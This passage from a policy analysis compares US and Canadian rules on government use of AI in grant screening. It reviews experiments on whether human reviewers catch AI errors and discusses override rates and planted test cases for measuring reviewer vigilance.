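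### Would the memorandum reach the health department's grant screening?

In December 2025, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), part of the US health department, reportedly ordered a scan of grants for mismatches with its priorities. The scan is a good test of M-25-21 because a flag can affect a researcher's funding even though staff make the final decision.

The tool may not count as AI under the US memorandum, which excludes software that follows only rules written by people. A search for a fixed list of words would therefore not have to meet the memorandum's minimum practices. The Canadian directive would cover the same search if officials used it to help judge grants. The Canadian approach makes more sense for applicants, because a crude word list can delay a grant just as a language model can.

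If the tool does use machine learning, NIH could argue that its flags are not a principal basis for any decision, because staff read the flagged grants and decide for themselves. That might be true of decisions to cancel grants, but it is harder to argue about delays. If a flag alone puts a renewal on hold for two months, it is the main reason for the hold, and a laboratory may be unable to pay its staff in the meantime.

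NIH could also argue that grants are not among the 15 listed uses. The closest entry covers "critical federal services, processes, and benefits", with loans and public housing as examples. But the list is not exhaustive, and the general definition includes effects on organisations as well as individuals. The NEH ruling also strengthens the case for treating the scan as high-impact, because if cancelling a grant for its viewpoint violates the First Amendment, a tool that picks out grants by viewpoint affects civil liberties.

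A machine-learning version of the scan is therefore probably high-impact, at least if a flag can stop or delay funding. But NIH makes that judgement itself. Since the memorandum doesn't clearly presume that grant decisions are high-impact, NIH could treat the scan as an ordinary use without publishing its reasons.

The memorandum would give a researcher who disagreed little to rely on. It states that it creates no rights or obligations for the public, and in December 2025 the deadline for the minimum practices was four months away. She would need another legal basis, such as the constitutional claims that succeeded against the NEH cancellations.

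### Graded levels and a single threshold

The two sets of rules would treat a grant-screening tool differently in several ways.

| | Canada | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Search for a fixed list of words | Covered if it assists or replaces judgement | Not covered |
| Pilot that affects real applicants | Covered | Exempt under certain conditions |
| Human involvement | A person must decide at Levels III and IV | "Suitable" oversight of every high-impact use |
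| Exceptions | A government-wide board decides | The agency's chief AI officer decides |
| Documents the public can see | The assessment and, from Level II, an expert review | A list of uses, and summaries of waivers |

Grading human involvement lets departments save their officers' time for decisions where a mistake does more damage. But a level applies to a whole system, even though its decisions may differ greatly. A Level II tool could reject applications for both a small travel grant and a fellowship that pays someone's salary without a person deciding either case.

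Canada could reduce this problem by tying human involvement to a decision's result as well as its level. The draft already does this for explanations, which a department owes to an individual only when it refuses something or takes regulatory action. A similar rule for human review would require someone to read a proposal before the department rejects it, but not before the department sends it to experts. The "la Caixa" Foundation already works this way.

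Some critics would go further. Policy Options' *Carney's AI push risks harm as Ottawa automates public services* (2026) cites immigration errors and social assistance breakdowns as examples of services failing without human judgement. Such failures support human review where errors are serious, but they don't show that a person should approve every low-risk output.

The single US threshold is simpler, and it lets an agency fit human oversight to the tool. But "suitable" oversight could mean an officer who reads every rejected proposal or one who watches a dashboard. Waivers are another risk, because the chief AI officer who grants them is also responsible for promoting AI in the agency. After a government shutdown like the one that left NSF with a backlog, that officer might well decide that reading every rejected proposal would impede critical operations.

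Still, a US agency that waives a safeguard leaves a public record of doing so. Canada's rules let a department use a Level II tool to reject people automatically, without an exception.

### Agencies that classify their own systems

In both countries, the body that wants to use a tool decides how risky the tool is. The World Privacy Forum (2024) notes that the Canadian questionnaire relies on self-assessment. A department has good reason to prefer a low level because it means less work and fewer approvals. If the department underestimates the risk enough to reach Level I, it also avoids the expert review that might have caught the error.

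The Canadian instructions make departments more likely to underestimate risk. Staff who don't know the answer to a question are supposed to choose the option with the lowest score, which on a risk question means the lowest risk. Suppose two departments use identical tools. One investigates how long a rejection affects researchers and finds that the effects last for years, while the other never looks into it. The second department would give its tool fewer points.

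Publication lets outsiders check self-assessments, but this is a much stronger defence of self-assessment in Canada than in the United States. In Canada, a published assessment can include the department's answers as well as its score. An applicant could see that the department had described the loss of a three-year grant as "reversible" and explain why it was not. At Level II and above, she could also compare the answers with the expert review. In the United States, outsiders can't check an impact assessment if the agency doesn't publish it.

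Even in Canada, publishing an assessment works only if someone reads it and the department responds. Rejected applicants rarely have the time or technical knowledge to work through a long questionnaire, and many of the answers concern facts that only the department knows. The Secretariat could test the levels more reliably by giving the same system's documents to two independent teams and comparing their scores. If the teams often reached different levels, how much human review an applicant gets would depend partly on who filled in the form.

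## Experiments on people who check AI recommendations

Canada requires a person to make the final decision at Level III, and the US memorandum calls for "suitable" oversight of high-impact systems. Both rules depend on reviewers noticing when the AI is wrong. Researchers have tested this by showing AI recommendations to some people but not to others and comparing their decisions.

### Screening entries to an innovation challenge

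The experiment most like grant screening took place at MIT Solve, a programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that runs competitions for technology with a social purpose. Its staff normally remove about half of the entries before outside judges see the rest. In spring 2024, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues randomly picked 48 of the 531 entries to a health challenge and had 228 people screen them (*The Narrative AI Advantage*, 2025). The screeners were 72 MIT Solve staff, reviewers or affiliates and 156 students or recent graduates.

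GPT-4, a leading language model at the time, had already judged each entry against MIT Solve's five criteria. Three are fairly factual, such as whether the team has at least a prototype, and two are matters of opinion, such as whether the entry is good enough to be worth an outside judge's time. Each screener worked under two of three conditions: no recommendation, GPT-4's pass or fail on each criterion, and the same verdicts with written reasons. Screeners had two and a half minutes per entry, on a timer.

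This is how often the screeners' decisions matched GPT-4's:

| Entries | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation only | Recommendation with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 54% | 73% | 75% |
| GPT-4 would pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| GPT-4 would reject on a factual criterion | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| GPT-4 would reject as a matter of opinion | 24% | 44% | 56% |

The written reasons mattered most in the last row, where screeners can't look up the right answer. Screeners kept about three-quarters of these entries without a recommendation, but fewer than half when they saw the recommendation and its reasons. GPT-4 swayed the experts and the students about equally.

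Following a recommendation is a mistake only if the recommendation is wrong, so Lane and colleagues also had MIT Solve judges rate the entries. Without AI, the entries that screeners passed scored 0.15 points higher for innovativeness than those they rejected. The gap was 0.37 points when screeners saw only GPT-4's recommendations and 0.31 when they also saw its reasons. The recommendations therefore seem to have helped screeners choose, but adding reasons didn't improve their choices further.

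Later versions of the study are less favourable to written reasons. The conference version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), still found that screeners did better with AI recommendations than without them, whether or not the AI gave reasons. But it warned that reasons may lead people to reject more of the promising, unconventional entries. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) describes the newest version, in which only bare recommendations improved decisions. Screeners who also saw reasons more often rejected entries that an independent expert panel wanted to advance. No version found that recommendations with reasons worked better than bare ones.

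The 3,002 decisions provide limited evidence on quality because they concern only 48 entries, each with one fixed recommendation. The organisers wanted to remove more than half of the entries, so the researchers deliberately set a strict threshold, at which GPT-4 rejected 28 of the 48. The screeners were much more lenient, so there were many decisions the AI could change. The comparison group saw no recommendations but could open an AI-written summary of each entry, so it was not entirely free of AI.

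Models have improved greatly since GPT-4. A newer one might make fewer mistakes but give more convincing explanations for them, and this experiment can't show which effect would be larger. Explanations have also caused problems outside innovation contests. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) describes a study published in Nature Medicine in August 2026, in which explanations sometimes did more harm than good when family doctors and laypeople judged medical images.

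### Professionals overseeing a biased system

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct an AI system that discriminates (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers against the clock and play a game that measured how much of a loan they would repay. They used the results to train models to predict who would make a good employee or borrower. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models did not receive that information.

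In summer 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of these applicants. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed. About a third had no AI, a third had a fair model and a third had a generic one. The researchers told both AI groups what their model did, and warned those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

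The professionals followed the generic model as often as the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent the generic model's discrimination. The fair model reduced gender bias but not bias by nationality. Germans and Italians tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality, and some overrode the fair model to favor them. Letting people override a system can therefore add bias as well as remove it.

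The Commission's summaries of the result differ. EU Policy Lab (2024) wrote that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", while EU Policy Lab (2025) stressed that they were just as likely to follow a fair system as an unfair one. Both can be true if overseers gave little weight to both systems. However much they relied on the AI overall, the professionals in this experiment did not reject bad advice more often than good advice, as a useful reviewer would.

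Their pay may be part of the reason. They earned more for picking strong performers, and the generic models were more accurate than the fair ones in the researchers' tests (about 92% against 85% for lending), so a professional who followed a generic model may have been trying to earn more. Real employers create similar incentives, and in follow-up interviews participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also asked for better guidance on when to override the AI's recommendations.

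Incentives can discourage people from looking for bias. In an experiment by Alex Chan of Harvard Business School, participants acted as lending officers and reviewed real requests for $10,000 loans. *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) reports that they often chose not to see why the AI had rated one borrower as riskier than another, although the explanation might have revealed that race or gender played a part. They were most likely to skip the explanation when their bonus depended on repayment. A grant officer judged only on how quickly she clears the backlog has a similar reason to skip it.

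### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Results like these support Ben Green's argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. The policies assume that people can do this effectively, but he argues that the evidence suggests otherwise. People defer to wrong recommendations, and when they override a system, they often make the decision worse.

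Green argues that such a policy does more harm than good, because the promise of human oversight makes a flawed system look safe enough to adopt. When the system then harms someone, the agency and the company that supplied it can blame the official who was supposed to catch the error, even if that official had no say in choosing the system and no practical way to check it. The NEH cancellations come close to this, because the letters carried the typed signature of an acting chairman who had objected to some of the cancellations.

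Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to produce evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review the agency's case, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval. US policy has mostly kept moving away from this approach. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes human review as quickly becoming the default safeguard in rules on government AI.

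One reply is that oversight varies too much to judge in general. Walter (2023), in a policy brief on the EU's AI Act, agrees that people are unreliable overseers in many situations. He recommends testing oversight and not relying on it where it fails to prevent harm. Green could accept most of this, since he also wants evidence before adoption. But they would still disagree about a system whose oversight passes the test, because Green would also require public approval.

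In the MIT Solve experiment, screeners chose better entries with GPT-4's recommendations than without them, probably because the AI corrected lenient screeners. The result therefore probably doesn't contradict Green, whose argument concerns whether people correct the AI. Other research supports his doubts. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* collects studies of radiology, baggage screening and face matching in which people working with AI did worse than the AI alone. Those tasks have right answers, but it is harder to say who did worse when a reviewer and a model disagree about a grant proposal.

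Human oversight may also have benefits beyond catching errors. *Better Together*, an article on the AI Act, links it to accountability and empathy as well as to correcting bias. A person can listen to an applicant, consider circumstances missing from the form, and take responsibility for the decision. This is a good argument for having people hear appeals, but a weaker one for having an officer approve a list of rejections, because the officer never hears from the applicants.

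Perhaps the strongest reply is that a weak check is better than none. In the earlier example, a tool whose scores correlated at 0.26 with expert scores lost about 23 of the 100 proposals worth funding when it removed the lowest-scoring 40%. Suppose reviewers rescue eight of those 23. If the funder would have used the tool anyway, the reviewers save eight good projects. But if the funder would have kept full expert review, and adopted the tool only because the reviewers made it seem acceptable, the change loses the other 15. Whether Green is right about a particular funder therefore depends partly on what that funder would have done without the promise of human oversight.

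### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

In interviews after the MIT Solve experiment, several screeners said they would have liked to form their own opinion before seeing GPT-4's. Two older experiments tested this approach.

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos asked 199 people online to make meals healthier by swapping ingredients, with advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some participants had to decide for themselves before seeing the advice, while others had to wait for it or ask for it. Across these three designs combined, participants were less likely to follow wrong advice than when they saw a recommendation and an explanation straight away. Participants liked the most effective designs least.

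In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues studied 19 veterinary radiologists who read X-rays with the help of an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the tool's answer agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. Recording an answer first did not make them slower.

There is therefore reasonable evidence that judging first makes reviewers more independent, but it's less clear that it makes them more accurate. A funder that worries mainly about false rejections could still have reviewers record a decision before seeing the AI's output, and then let them reverse a rejection but not a decision to keep a proposal.

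This protection would use up much of the time the funder hoped to save. At MIT Solve, screeners who hadn't seen GPT-4's recommendations kept 62% of the entries that GPT-4 would have rejected. If grant reviewers were equally lenient, more than half of the flagged proposals would go on to full review.

Funders should also reconsider when reviewers see the AI's written reasons. Applicants need those reasons to contest a rejection, but a reviewer who reads them first may stop assessing the proposal for herself. The funder can generate the reasons for the applicant's letter and withhold them from the reviewer until she has decided. It can still tell her which criterion a proposal failed, since the MIT Solve recommendations without written reasons did that too. Of the design choices, delaying the reasons has the most direct support, though nearly all of it comes from a single experiment.

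### Second reviewers, written reasons and caseloads

MIT Solve normally has two people screen each entry independently, and they meet only if they disagree. None of these experiments tested whether a second reviewer catches more of an AI system's errors. Where one objection is enough to save a proposal, as at the "la Caixa" Foundation, the second reviewer can save some that the first missed. But if both have read the same persuasive paragraph from the AI, it may mislead them about the same proposals, in which case the second reviewer will add little. A funder that pays for two reviewers should therefore show the AI's output to only one of them.

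Many institutions ask reviewers to explain a decision only when they override the AI. This makes agreeing quicker and less risky for a busy reviewer. Requiring a short reason for every decision would remove that advantage. The rule is sensible, but the experiments described here did not test it, and it could easily become a formality because reviewers who can see the AI's reasons can rephrase them in a few seconds. Asking reviewers to cite a passage in the proposal that supports their decision would make this harder, especially if they had to do so before seeing the AI's reasons.

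Caseload limits are appealing because reviewers can be short of time. In Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), Green says that staff who review decisions to ban email accounts are "on a tight schedule" and have many cases. The experiments give little guidance on where to set the limit. Everyone at MIT Solve had the same two and a half minutes, so the results can't show whether people with ten minutes would have resisted GPT-4 better.

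The MIT Solve data offer weak evidence that even short sessions change how people judge. People screened 10 to 30 entries in sessions of 60 to 90 minutes. In the second half, they spent about 25 seconds less on each entry and were about five percentage points less likely to pass it. Practice could explain the speed but doesn't obviously explain why they became stricter. A funder could check for the same pattern by giving officers proposals in random order and comparing their decisions early and late in a shift.

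### What an override rate can show

Institutions often track how many of the system's recommendations their reviewers reject. This override rate depends on how often the system is wrong, how many of its errors the reviewer catches, and how many correct recommendations she reverses by mistake. If e is the share of recommendations that are wrong, c the share of those that she overrides, and f the share of correct ones that she overrides, then

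override rate = ec + (1 − e)f.

Very different reviewers can therefore have the same rate. Suppose three reviewers each check 1,000 recommendations:

| | Careful reviewer, good system | Passive reviewer, poor system | Erratic reviewer, good system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 20 | 200 | 20 |
| Errors the reviewer catches | 18 | 20 | 6 |
| Correct recommendations reversed | 10 | 8 | 294 |
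| Override rate | 2.8% | 2.8% | 30% |
| Wrong decisions after review | 12 | 188 | 308 |

The careful and passive reviewers both override 28 recommendations, but the passive one leaves more than 15 times as many wrong decisions. A court that looked only at how closely outcomes followed the score, as in the SCHUFA case, couldn't tell the two reviewers apart. The erratic reviewer has the highest override rate but does the most damage, because she overrides 30% of recommendations regardless of whether they are right.

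An override rate is easier to interpret alongside the rate at which people disagree with the AI when they can't see its answer. At MIT Solve, screeners overrode 27% of GPT-4's bare recommendations, while those who saw no recommendation disagreed with GPT-4 in 46% of cases. Seeing its answer therefore removed about two-fifths of the disagreement. At the "la Caixa" Foundation in 2025, reviewers rescued 38% of flagged proposals, but there is no such baseline for that figure. Having reviewers judge a random share of cases before seeing the flag would provide one.

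This comparison shows how much the AI influences reviewers, but not whether it improves their decisions. A low override rate may also mean something different as the system improves. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 résumés and gave some of them better AI recommendations than others. Recruiters with the better AI were less accurate than those with the worse one, because they made less effort. A funder whose override rate falls after an upgrade might have a better model, less attentive officers, or both.

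### Planting known errors

The direct way to tell the careful reviewer from the passive one is to hide cases with known answers among the real ones. The careful reviewer catches 90% of errors and the passive one 10%, so five planted errors would usually be enough to tell them apart. The careful reviewer would catch at least four of the five 92% of the time, and the passive one less than once in 2,000 tests. Telling a reviewer who catches 80% of errors from one who catches 60% would take many more planted errors.

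For grant screening, a funder could take past proposals that experts had rated highly, attach a low AI score, and see whether officers overrule it. It should also include proposals that experts had rated poorly, again with low AI scores, because otherwise an officer who overrules every low score would look perfect. The funder would need the original applicants' permission and would have to avoid proposals that the officers might recognise.

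Airports already do something similar by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. Planted cases may also help keep reviewers alert, because people tend to miss things they rarely encounter. In an experiment that Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005, people searched cluttered images for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

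Searching an image is very different from judging a research proposal, so the evidence that planted cases would keep grant reviewers attentive is indirect. The case for using them to measure whether reviewers catch errors is stronger, but they test only for the kinds of error that the funder thought to plant. If the model scores proposals for acoustic reef monitoring too low, and the staff who choose the test cases don't recognise the value of that work, the test won't include a wrongly rejected proposal like the marine biologist's.
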